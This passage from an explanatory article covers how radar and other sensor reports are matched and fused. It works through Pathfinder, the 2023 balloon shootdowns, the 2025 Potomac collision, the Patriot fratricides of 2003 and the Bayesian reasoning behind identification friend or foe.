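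NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, is responsible for the airspace. Its commander, Gortney (2015), told Congress in *Statement of Admiral William E. Gortney* that several sensors had detected the gyrocopter. But it flew so low and slowly that it fell below the threshold for telling aircraft from birds, weather and terrain. At the same hearing he said, "We did not have a detection", according to HeraldNet's *FAA chief*. The two statements are compatible if he meant in the second that the sensors had picked up echoes but nobody had recognised an aircraft.

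Huerta, speaking for the FAA, said the gyrocopter had appeared on its radar as an intermittent dot, like many others that were not aircraft, and that filters removed most such dots from controllers' screens. Afterwards, an analyst who knew roughly when and where Hughes had taken off searched the unfiltered data and found a slow-moving dot that travelled from Gettysburg to the Capitol.

General Glen VanHerck, a later NORAD commander, blamed separate systems, telling an Air Force Association symposium in February 2021 that "no single system had full awareness or saw that gyrocopter", Air Force Times reported. His remedy was Pathfinder, a program that NORAD and US Northern Command had developed with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The prototype took in live radar feeds, aircraft transponder broadcasts, FAA flight plans and weather data. It joined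 matching reports into tracks and used machine learning to filter out noise and classify objects. VanHerck said the gyrocopter was "easily detected" when NORAD ran the recorded data from 2015 through the prototype.

Separate systems are only part of the explanation. Huerta testified that the FAA already sent the Defense Department its unfiltered radar feed in real time, so that the military could apply its own filters. The military therefore had at least one useful source from the other network, but still had no way to pick out the right dot in time. Pathfinder added sources and also changed how software processed them, so the replay does not show how much of the improvement came from sharing.

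The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. The testers knew that the recording contained a gyrocopter, and VanHerck did not say how many other objects Pathfinder flagged that day. A system that raised an alert for every slow-moving dot, including birds, would also have found Hughes. The Pathfinder team also replayed other cases in which NORAD had missed something, and the prototype raised alerts where the older systems had not. But replaying known failures can only show whether a new system would have caught them. A fairer test would include many ordinary days and count the alerts on each.

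NORAD also tried live flights. Popular Science's *NORAD Tests System For Tracking Gyrocopters* describes an exercise after the landing in which four ultralight aircraft, including gyrocopters, flew around Washington to test whether radar could detect them. Unlike a replay of the data, live flights can test whether operators notice a small aircraft soon enough to act.

VanHerck's best-known figure for the wider problem comes from a September 2021 talk, reported in The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander*, in which he said that in "about 98% of the data, the domain awareness isn't even shared". He was referring to commercial and other government data as well as military data, but did not explain how the figure was measured. A share of records would differ greatly from a share of useful information. The radar in the earlier example turns 10,000 echoes into 200 tracks, so an owner who shared one report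 per track would leave 98% of the echoes unshared, even if nearly all of those were birds and rain. The figure supports the claim that much data stays with its owners, but it can't show how many threats anyone is missing.

VanHerck said at the February 2021 symposium that Pathfinder was already running in NORAD's regional air defence sectors, which had previously passed data by phone. It could combine more than 300 sensors, and the Defense Innovation Unit's director, Mike Brown, said it had "cut minutes" from the decision about a suspected attack, which commanders have about 12 minutes to make. The programme's director, Colonel Ross Morrell, had been more cautious in 2020, when he said he could offer no measurements of whether it sped up the work. Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* reported in April 2021 that the system was still moving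 towards operational acceptance, under a contract worth up to $100 million over five years.

Other systems have since taken on similar work. In August 2024 Northern Command was moving to the Maven Smart System, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. The Air Force's Cloud-Based Command and Control system combines hundreds of radar and data feeds for air defence (DefenseScoop, 2024). The Western Air Defense Sector describes it as a replacement for older command systems. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force has requested $39.2 million for a new NORAD and Northern Command effort that includes AI dashboards to fuse sensor feeds, according to Forecast International's *NORAD’s Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026). That account does not mention Pathfinder, and it is unclear whether the programme still exists under its own name.

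### The 2023 balloon and the radar filters

In late January 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon approached Alaska. According to the Heritage Foundation, other agencies warned NORAD the day before it came within radar range, and operators directed their radars to look for it. In the worked example, such a warning would raise the prior odds of an intruder. If it made those odds even, three echoes on one radar would bring them to 125 to 1 instead of 1 to 8. Without such warnings, NORAD had failed to detect four earlier balloons at the time they flew, according to Erickson's (2023) summary of a briefing by VanHerck.

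VanHerck told reporters that NORAD's radars used "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter (DefenseScoop). Other filters removed objects by size and altitude (FlightGlobal). Lieutenant-General Pelletier told Canadian MPs that NORAD had then gone back over its data and lowered the filter to pick up objects with lower speeds and weaker radar returns (openparliament.ca).

Fighter aircraft soon shot down three more objects, one off Alaska on 10 February, one over the Yukon on the 11th and one over Lake Huron on the 12th. The White House (2023) said the enhanced radar might at least partly explain the increase in detections. Both countries were also watching their airspace more closely, which may explain some of the increase.

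The episode shows a drawback of loosening a filter as well as the benefit. The radars could now detect small, slow objects, but NORAD had little experience of how many harmless ones there were. Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025) review the events and draw lessons about proportionate responses to non-threatening objects. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, told PBS that operators use filters because the full data can overwhelm them. A safer way to loosen a filter would be to send the extra detections to a separate display for some weeks and learn what normally flies in the area before anyone has to decide whether to shoot.

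### The 2025 collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs which data each crew had.

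Much of it concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft share their positions by radio. ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and ADS-B In equipment receives these broadcasts. The jet was broadcasting but could not receive. The helicopter's transponder could broadcast and its switch was on, but incorrect settings from its installation stopped it from broadcasting. The FAA had no ADS-B data from that helicopter for the previous two years.

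The NTSB found that the helicopter's missing broadcast would not have improved the information available to the controller or the jet's crew. The helicopter was already visible on radar because its transponder answered radar queries. Ground stations could also rebroadcast its radar position to any nearby aircraft with ADS-B In, the equipment that receives these broadcasts, but the jet did not have it.

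NTSB simulated the warnings that other equipment could have given and compared them with the real ones:

| Time before the collision | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 59 seconds | First alert from an ADS-B In display in the jet (simulated) | The jet had no such display |
| 48 seconds | Alert from a tablet app in the helicopter (simulated) | The helmets could not play its sound, and Army pilots did not usually watch tablets on low-level routes |
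| About 21 seconds | Conflict alert on the controller's radar display | The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and they said yes |
| 19 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" from the jet's collision-avoidance system | The crew heard it, but the voice did not tell them where to look |

The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it. A warning at 19 seconds leaves 6.5 seconds to spare, and one at 59 seconds leaves 46.5.

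A filter also withheld the most useful warning, an instruction to climb or descend. The jet's system doesn't give these instructions below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers set that limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering false alerts. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, allowing instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 65% with the existing system and more than 90% with its successor. The simulated pilots always obeyed promptly, so real crews might benefit less.

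Extra alerts might not have helped the controller, who was handling both helicopters and airliners and had 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the crash. Homendy's (2026) testimony as NTSB chairwoman, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites a study in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect an abnormal event, depending on the event.

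Stored data had also contained warnings for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The counts do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight, so many encounters may have been within the rules. The FAA did not routinely pool this kind of data for analysis.

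The statistics that airlines did pool were misleading because of the 900-foot limit. The collision-avoidance system issued no climb or descend instructions in the last part of an approach, so counts of those instructions excluded encounters there. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the lower-level "traffic" warnings either. The airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 climb or descend instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationwide.

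The Army had even less information. It did not monitor its Black Hawks' flight data for safety, and its near-miss database contained no reports from the area. An FAA analysis of radar data from January 2024 to January 2025 found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of the route exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

Better data sharing might have made the danger harder to ignore, but people had already pointed it out. Members of a working group of tower controllers told investigators they had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near collision in 2013. The group later asked the FAA to mark the area as a "hotspot" on the helicopter chart, but the charting office declined because its specification reserved that term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor, while its probable cause included the FAA's placement of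 the route and its failure to act on data and recommendations it already had.

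## Matching reports to objects and combining them

Once reports from several owners arrive in one place, software matches and combines them in six steps. It converts the reports to a common clock and coordinate system, corrects for misaligned sensors, predicts where each known object should be, tests which reports could belong to each object, assigns the reports to objects, and updates the estimate for each object. For two radars and one aircraft, the arithmetic takes only a few lines.

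### Two radars and one airliner

An airliner is flying east from a port at 250 metres per second. Radar A places it 10.0 km east of the port with an error of 0.3 km, and radar B places it at 10.8 km with an error of 0.4 km, where each error is one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a report falls within one standard deviation of the true position about 68% of the time and within two about 95%.

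The software has to judge whether a gap of 0.8 km is too large for a single aircraft. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so:

gap = 0.8 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 combined errors

To test whether two reports describe the same aircraft, the software divides the distance between them by their combined error. A common limit for this ratio is three, and the software treats reports within the limit as one aircraft. Engineers call this test gating, and they call the ratio the Mahalanobis distance when it covers two or three dimensions.

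The software then averages the reports, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its error:

position = (10.0/0.3² + 10.8/0.4²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.4²) = 10.29 km

error = 1 / √(1/0.3² + 1/0.4²) = 0.24 km

Radar A gets 64% of the weight because it is more precise. The combined error is smaller than either radar's own, which is the main benefit of fusion. But the error formula doesn't account for the distance between the two reports. If they came from different aircraft, the software would still give an error of 0.24 km, for a position where neither aircraft is. The residuals, which are the differences between each sensor's report and the value expected from the combined estimate, give a better warning of such a mismatch. Here they are −0.29 km for A and +0.51 km for B, and neither is unusually large.

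### Clocks, maps and misaligned antennas

Radar A's figure of 10.0 km already includes a correction for the time between the two radars' echoes. Radar A's last echo came four seconds before radar B's and placed the airliner at 9.0 km, with an error of 0.28 km. The airliner flew another 1.0 km in those four seconds. Its speed is uncertain by 25 metres per second, which introduces a further error of 0.1 km and raises the total to 0.30 km. Without the correction, the reports would be 1.8 km apart, or 3.7 times their combined error, and the software would display two aircraft.

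The correction relies on timestamps that record when the echo reached the antenna, not when the message reached the network. Reports also arrive out of order if one link is slower than another. The software can keep a few seconds of history and recalculate from the moment the late report describes, or discard the report and lose its evidence.

Putting everything on one map involves similar details. Radar measures distance in a straight line, so an aircraft 10 km up and 20 km from the antenna is only 17.3 km away on the map. One radar may measure bearings from true north and another from magnetic north, which can differ by several degrees. The software also needs each antenna's position, which is harder to determine on a ship. *From NTDS to JADC2*, a personal-blog essay about the US Navy's early track-sharing network, gives the example of two ships whose positions were wrong by 1 and 1.5 nautical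 miles, so their reports of the same aircraft could be up to 2.5 nautical miles apart. Satellite navigation removed most of that error.

Misaligned antennas remain a problem. Suppose radar B stands 100 km south of the airliner, and its mounting has slipped by 0.7 degrees. At that distance the slip shifts its reports sideways by about 1.2 km, so radar B places the airliner at 12.0 km instead of 10.8 km. The gap from radar A grows to 2.0 km, or four times the combined error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 matches. The software therefore treats the reports as coming from two aircraft and displays a false one beside the real one.

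If the antenna slips the other way, the answer is worse but the display shows no problem. Radar B then reports 9.6 km, which differs from radar A's report by only 0.8 times their combined error, so the two match easily. The combined position moves to 9.86 km, 0.43 km from the earlier answer, although the stated error is still 0.24 km. More reports don't reduce this error, because misalignment shifts all of them in the same direction.

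Engineers find the slip by comparing the two radars' position readings for many aircraft. For one aircraft, the difference between the readings varies at random by about 0.5 km. Averaged over 100 aircraft at similar distances, the random part shrinks to 0.05 km, so a steady 1.2 km offset stands out. The comparison can't show which radar has slipped, so engineers also need a third reference, such as aircraft that broadcast their satellite-derived positions, provided the broadcasts aren't falsified.

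The software needs matched reports to measure the misalignment, but it has to correct the misalignment to match reports, a circularity that *From NTDS to JADC2* also describes. It can start with isolated aircraft, which have only one plausible match. It also has to repeat the measurement, because antennas shift as metal heats up, structures flex and components age. Widening the limit to five combined errors would remove the false aircraft without any of this work, but it would also merge real aircraft up to 2.5 km apart.

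### Predicting and assigning

Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It first moves each track forward to the time of the next report, increasing the error to allow for what the object may have done in between. It then averages the prediction with the report, weighting each by its precision, as in the example. The prediction becomes less precise as the time between reports grows. An uncertainty of 25 metres per second in velocity adds 0.1 km of error after four seconds but 1.5 km after a minute, by which time reports from several aircraft may fall within the limit.

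Turns cause larger errors, because a filter that assumes straight flight predicts a position outside the curve. One remedy is an interacting multiple model filter, which runs several motion models side by side, such as steady speed, steady acceleration and a steady turn, and gives more weight to whichever has predicted best recently.

With a limit of three errors, the test rejects about one true match in 370. For 200 aircraft, each reported every four seconds, that is roughly one wrong rejection every eight seconds. A limit of two errors would cause about nine every four seconds. Trackers therefore usually wait for several unmatched reports in a row before declaring a new aircraft.

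Assignment gets harder when aircraft are close together. Suppose radar A tracks a second aircraft at 11.5 km as well as the one at 10.0 km, and radar B reports objects at 10.8 and 12.4 km. The aircraft are at different heights, but neither radar measures height. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour assignment, matches the closest pair first, which here is the report at 10.8 and the track at 11.5, 0.7 km apart. The report at 12.4 is then too far from the remaining track at 10.0 to match, so the software displays three aircraft when there are two.

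Global nearest-neighbour assignment chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total of squared gaps. Here it matches 10.0 with 10.8 and 11.5 with 12.4, and both gaps are less than twice the combined error. Ten tracks and ten reports can pair up in 3.6 million ways, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best set without trying them all. Radar B's two reports are 0.8 and 0.9 km east of the radar A tracks they match. If other aircraft show the same offset, someone should check the radars' alignment.

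Sometimes a report fits two tracks almost equally well. If radar B misses one of the aircraft and sends only the report at 10.8 km, that report is 1.6 errors from one track and 1.4 from the other. If both aircraft were equally likely to produce it, the probabilities that it belongs to each track are 43% and 57%. Nearest-neighbour assignment picks the second track and will be wrong 43% of the time.

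Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps both explanations open. If the next report fits the first explanation ten times as well as the second, the first's probability rises from 43% to 88%, and the software can correct the track. The number of explanations can double with every ambiguous report, reaching 1,024 after ten, so the software has to drop the unlikely ones. Waiting for more reports also takes time that a defender may not have. Meanwhile, the display usually shows only the leading explanation, but operators need to know when the runner-up is nearly as likely.

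Joint probabilistic data association avoids the wait by moving each track part of the way towards every report that might belong to it, in proportion to the probability that it does. Two close tracks can then drift together. The full calculation also grows very quickly with the number of aircraft, and according to *From NTDS to JADC2*, engineers who evaluated it in the 1990s found it too slow for the Navy's combat systems. Global nearest-neighbour assignment is usually enough for airliners kept several kilometres apart. The methods that need more computation are worth using for formations, swarms and crossing paths.

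### When learning helps

Neural networks trained on recorded data can replace parts of this sequence. The strongest recent evidence is for detection. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to detect small targets among radar reflections from waves, which produce irregular spikes that are hard to describe with an equation. A conventional tracker then follows the targets. The combination outperformed existing methods in every scenario tested. The paper leaves closely spaced targets and learned association for later work, so it provides little evidence about the hardest matching problems.

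*IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) adds a transformer to the standard motion models used for prediction. The tracker weights the network's prediction against those of the physical models for steady speed, acceleration and turning, so it can rely on the network for complicated manoeuvres and on the physical models when the network predicts badly.

In matching reports to objects, machine learning mainly provides extra information. In its review of methods for driverless cars, *OptiPMB* (2025) describes networks that turn each camera image into a set of numbers, so that the tracker can compare a pedestrian's appearance as well as position. A conventional algorithm then assigns reports to objects. Even networks that detect objects and link them across frames in a single step needed a conventional algorithm for the final one-to-one matches.

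Learning therefore helps most when a sensor records much more than a position and the training data resembles the conditions of use. It can't improve the average of radar A and radar B, because the formula already gives the most precise weighted average of two independent reports with known errors. If the stated errors are wrong, a better network later in the process won't correct them.

### Double counting

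Suppose radar A sends its report directly to a command centre and also to a neighbouring base, which forwards it to the centre. The centre receives the same measurement twice, 10.0 km with an error of 0.3 km. If its software treats the copies as independent, the stated error falls to 0.3/√2, or 0.21 km, although nobody has measured anything new. Adding radar B's report then gives 10.18 km with an error of 0.19 km, instead of 10.29 km with an error of 0.24 km. Counting radar A's report twice moves the estimate towards A's measurement and makes it look more certain than it should.

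Networks with loops can make this much worse. If both radars' reports circulate until the software has counted each nine times, their stated errors shrink to 0.10 and 0.13 km. The gap is still 0.8 km, but it is now 4.8 times the combined error, so the software treats one airliner as two.

Exact copies are fairly easy to catch, but partial overlap is harder. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes drones that track objects at sea, lists several causes. Two drones may have started from the same earlier estimate, used some of the same observations, or received information relayed by a third. They may also assume the same kind of motion. If an airliner turns while two trackers assume straight flight, both tracks will lag on the same side of the curve, even if the trackers share no radar data.

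*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) measures the effect in a simulation of drone tracks from different operators. The simulation increased the share of error common to both tracks while keeping each track's own error fixed. It took 500 samples at each level of shared error for each of ten random starting points. As the shared error grew, fusion that assumed independent errors became more overconfident, with the true position falling inside its stated 95% region less often. Engineers can run the same check on a real network with aircraft whose positions they know. If far fewer than 95% of those positions fall within the stated 95% regions, the stated errors are wrong.

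The most direct remedy is to record the provenance of each report. Each report carries an identifier made up of the sensor, the time and a serial number, and the receiving software discards any report whose identifier it already has. A combined track needs a list of all the reports that went into it. Suppose the centre already has radar A's report when it receives a combined track of 10.29 km with an error of 0.24 km, labelled "A and B". The centre can subtract A's precision of 11.1 from the track's 17.4, which leaves 6.25, and recover radar B's original report of 10.8 km with an error of 0.4 km, so that it counts each radar only once.

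This works only if the list is complete. An older format may have no room for it, and a track that has run for ten minutes contains hundreds of past reports to list. If a guard between networks removes the radar's name to protect its location, it also removes the information needed to detect duplicates. The guard could instead replace the name with a code that means nothing to outsiders but stays the same for every report from that radar.

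Sharing measurements instead of finished tracks avoids much of the problem. According to *From NTDS to JADC2*, ships in the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability exchange radar measurements, and each ship runs the same tracking software on all of them. Sharing measurements has the same bandwidth and secrecy drawbacks as sharing raw detections.

### Covariance intersection and its cost

When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection, a rule that *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Julier and Uhlmann. Covariance is the version of squared error that covers several dimensions and the links between them. For a single dimension, the rule is:

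1/error² = w/error_A² + (1 − w)/error_B²

The position is an average with the same weights. Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions in full, whereas this rule takes a share of each, with the shares adding up to one. If radar A's report arrives twice, the stated error correctly stays at 0.3 km for any value of w.

The software picks the w that gives the smallest stated error. For radars A and B, that is w = 1, so it keeps radar A's estimate of 10.0 km, with its stated error of 0.30 km, and ignores radar B. If the radars were independent, this discards useful information, because combining the two reports would have justified a stated error of 0.24 km. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) contains a similar one-dimensional example in which the rule produces no gain in stated precision.

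Covariance intersection does better when the sensors have different strengths. With the coastal radar and port camera described at the start, ordinary fusion cut the radar's uncertainty from 30 by 140 m to 30 by 7 m. Covariance intersection with equal shares gives about 42 by 10 m, which is twice the area from ordinary fusion but a tenth of the area from the radar alone.

*State Estimation* (2026), a general treatment of the subject, attributes this pessimism to the rule treating all the data as completely correlated, so it cannot use whatever is independent. In the drone simulation, the rule avoided the severe overconfidence of ordinary fusion, but so did a plain average of the two tracks and their squared errors. A reference method given the true overlap stayed closest to the correct error. Even partial knowledge of the overlap is therefore useful. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated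 Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the rule that uses the known part of the correlation, such as the part caused by uncertainty in an object's own motion, which affects every tracker following it.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends covariance intersection for combining tracks from separate filters, where it is safe however much the tracks' information overlaps. But this guarantee assumes that each input's stated error is accurate and that both inputs describe the same object. The rule can't correct a slipped antenna or a wrong match, which is why the maritime drones apply a matching test before they use it. A sensible system uses ordinary weighting where provenance records show that reports are independent, and covariance intersection where those records are missing.

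### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged its missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period. With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, the board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

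Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft hadn't answered the battery's identification query. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. British investigators thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

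The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, had no access to the wider air picture, and had about one minute to decide. The investigators concluded that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British inquiry also found a transponder fault, but listed it as one of eight contributory factors.

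Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt (Ding, 2024).

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the batteries could communicate. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered a launch.

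The operators had treated two related errors as independent evidence. Suppose the odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 4,000, roughly the ratio of missiles to flights in that war. Suppose also that a battery is 100 times more likely to report "missile" when the track is a missile than when it is an aircraft. After one such report the odds are 1 to 40, so the track is still probably an aircraft. A second, independent report would raise them to 2.5 to 1 in favour of a missile. But if the same cause misled both batteries, the odds stay at 1 to 40.

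Accounts of that cause differ. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, instead described a false missile track, later attributed to radar interference. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the jet. The launch order is also in dispute. Hawley wrote that an officer had ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without realising or remembering that batteries in automatic mode would then fire.

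False tracks were common, according to Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). It cites a television reporter, Robert Riggs, who found that they had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, and that some crews had only unreliable mobile phones to check them with other batteries. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that when a pulse from one Patriot radar bounces off an aircraft and reaches a second radar, the second may register it as a late echo of its own pulse. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds would place a ghost track about 15 km behind the aircraft, and at some heights and distances the ghost would seem to fall like a ballistic missile. This is a guess, not an official finding. If Postol is right, placing more radars close together could create more ghosts.

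The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the network links and the ability to match each other's tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Tornado case supports the argument for better links, but the F/A-18 case shows that links can also spread a mistake unless the receiving software can identify which reports share a source or a likely cause of error.

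Automation left little chance to catch either mistake. The board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said operators were trained to trust the software. According to Hawley's 2007 report, earlier tests had revealed problems with track classification that developers hadn't fully fixed and trainers hadn't told crews about. An Army inquiry called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

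After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. The Army later added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017, Hawley was still reporting similar errors in tests of new software. Other crews have since shot down friendly aircraft for other reasons. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

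### Duplicates, ghosts and swapped labels

Operators can't inspect every match, but some failures leave recognisable patterns on the display:

| What the display shows | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of symbols whose sideways gap grows with distance from one radar | That radar's antenna has slipped | Its bearings to aircraft with known positions |
| Pairs whose gap lies along the flight path and is wider for faster aircraft | A wrong clock or a missing time correction | Timestamps at the antenna |
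| Pairs with the same gap and direction everywhere | A wrong antenna position on the map | The antenna's surveyed location |
| A track from one sensor where others should also detect the object | A ghost caused by interference or reflections | Other sensors' coverage, and whether the track vanishes when a nearby radar pauses |
| A name, height or speed that changes abruptly when two objects pass | Swapped labels | Each object's history before they met |

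An object that a second sensor doesn't confirm may still be real rather than a ghost, because a hill may block that sensor's view or a filter may remove the object's echo. Duplicates are easier to confirm, since two real aircraft rarely stay exactly the same distance apart through every turn.

Swapped labels are harder to notice. After a swap, each track carries the wrong aircraft's name, history or identification reply, but it still follows a real aircraft closely. The residuals therefore stay small, and no position test raises an alarm.

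A swap of this kind may have contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. Ding relates a reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, in which the Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis may then have merged that track with one from another ship, under the number 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked for the height of 4474 would have received that of the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

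The reconstruction isn't certain. Crew members may instead have read the airliner's shrinking distance as its height, and the display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Dotterway argued that Aegis should at least have alerted operators whenever it changed a track number. A system can also wait several hours before reusing a number, so that anyone who requests the old number gets a notice of the change instead of another aircraft's data.

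## Deciding what an object is

A track gives an object's position and speed, but operators also need to know what the object is and whose side it is on. These are separate questions. Kuwait and the United States both fly the F/A-18 fighter, for example, so recognising one doesn't reveal its nationality. Military displays usually label each track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. No sensor measures allegiance directly, so software and operators must infer it from several kinds of evidence.

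### Kinds of evidence

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship sends a coded radio query and a transponder in a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The delay before the reply gives the aircraft's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, so software can match the reply to the radar track at the same position. The current military format, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange, which makes a valid reply very hard to fake.

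Link 16, the radio data link on which American and allied forces exchange tracks, provides similar evidence without a query. Each aircraft on the link regularly broadcasts its position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message.

IFF and Link 16 both need working equipment in the aircraft, but other evidence doesn't depend on the aircraft's cooperation. Airliners keep to published routes, while an anti-ship missile heads for a ship. Radars differ in frequency and pulse pattern, so the signal from an aircraft's radar can often reveal the aircraft's type to a receiver that picks it up. A camera can show the aircraft's shape at short range, and a radar can sometimes detect the flicker that spinning engine blades add to an echo. Another ship or a headquarters may also share a label it already assigned.

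| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A valid encrypted reply almost proves that the aircraft is friendly | Equipment at either end can fail, or software can attach the reply to the wrong track |
| Link 16 position message | Where a friendly aircraft says it is | The link drops and an old position stays on the display |
| Flight path | Likely purpose | A jet coming in to land on a carrier also descends towards a ship |
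| Radio emissions | Type of radar, and so the likely type of aircraft | The crew can switch the radar off, and several countries may fly the same type |
| Shape | Type of aircraft | Distance, darkness and cloud hide it, and it doesn't settle nationality |
| Shared label | The judgement of someone who may have a better view | A copied mistake looks like agreement, as with the Patriot batteries in 2003 |

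### How much a missing reply proves

Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a contact is friendly, and it doesn't reply to an IFF query. A hostile aircraft can't give a valid reply, so it is always silent. A friendly aircraft with working equipment fails to reply 2% of the time, perhaps because a wing blocks its antenna during a turn. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances:

odds of a friend = 9 × 0.02 / 1 = 0.18 to 1, or about 15%

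Now suppose the ship's query equipment fails half the time. A friend gets no chance to reply during those failures and misses 2% of the remaining queries, so it is silent 51% of the time:

odds of a friend = 9 × 0.51 / 1 = 4.59 to 1, or about 82%

If the equipment is completely dead, every contact appears silent and the chance stays at 90%. The operator sees the same blank in all three cases, so the system must send a sensor's health status along with its data. A report of "no reply" should include whether the equipment passed its last self-test and when it last received a valid reply. If a display uses the same "unknown" symbol for "asked and got no answer" and "unable to ask", the operator can't tell a 15% chance from a 90% chance.

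Operators can also measure how well the equipment is working by querying aircraft they have already identified in other ways. If 20 known friends are in the air and 10 reply, the chance that a friend won't reply is about 50%, and the formula should use that figure. If five known friends in a row fail to reply, the equipment is almost certainly faulty, because working equipment would miss five independent replies about three times in a billion.

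Repeating the query adds much less evidence than it seems to. Software that treated ten silences as independent would make the same mistake as double counting a radar report. It would multiply the odds by 0.51 ten times, and the chance of a friend would fall from 82% to 1%. But if one fault lasts through all ten queries, the chance should stay at about 82%.

Silence doesn't show that an aircraft is hostile, even with perfect equipment, because airliners can't give the encrypted military reply. Suppose that of every 100 contacts, 90 are friendly, nine are airliners and one is hostile. If about two of the friendly aircraft fail to answer a query, the silent contacts will be those two, the nine airliners and the one enemy, so only about one silent contact in 12 is hostile.

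Other evidence can be added to the calculation in the same way, as long as it is independent. Suppose the contact must be either a friendly jet or a missile, and it is descending along a carrier's landing route, which a returning jet is ten times as likely as a missile to do. The chance that the contact is friendly rises from 15% to 64% if the IFF equipment works, and from 82% to 98% if it fails half the time.

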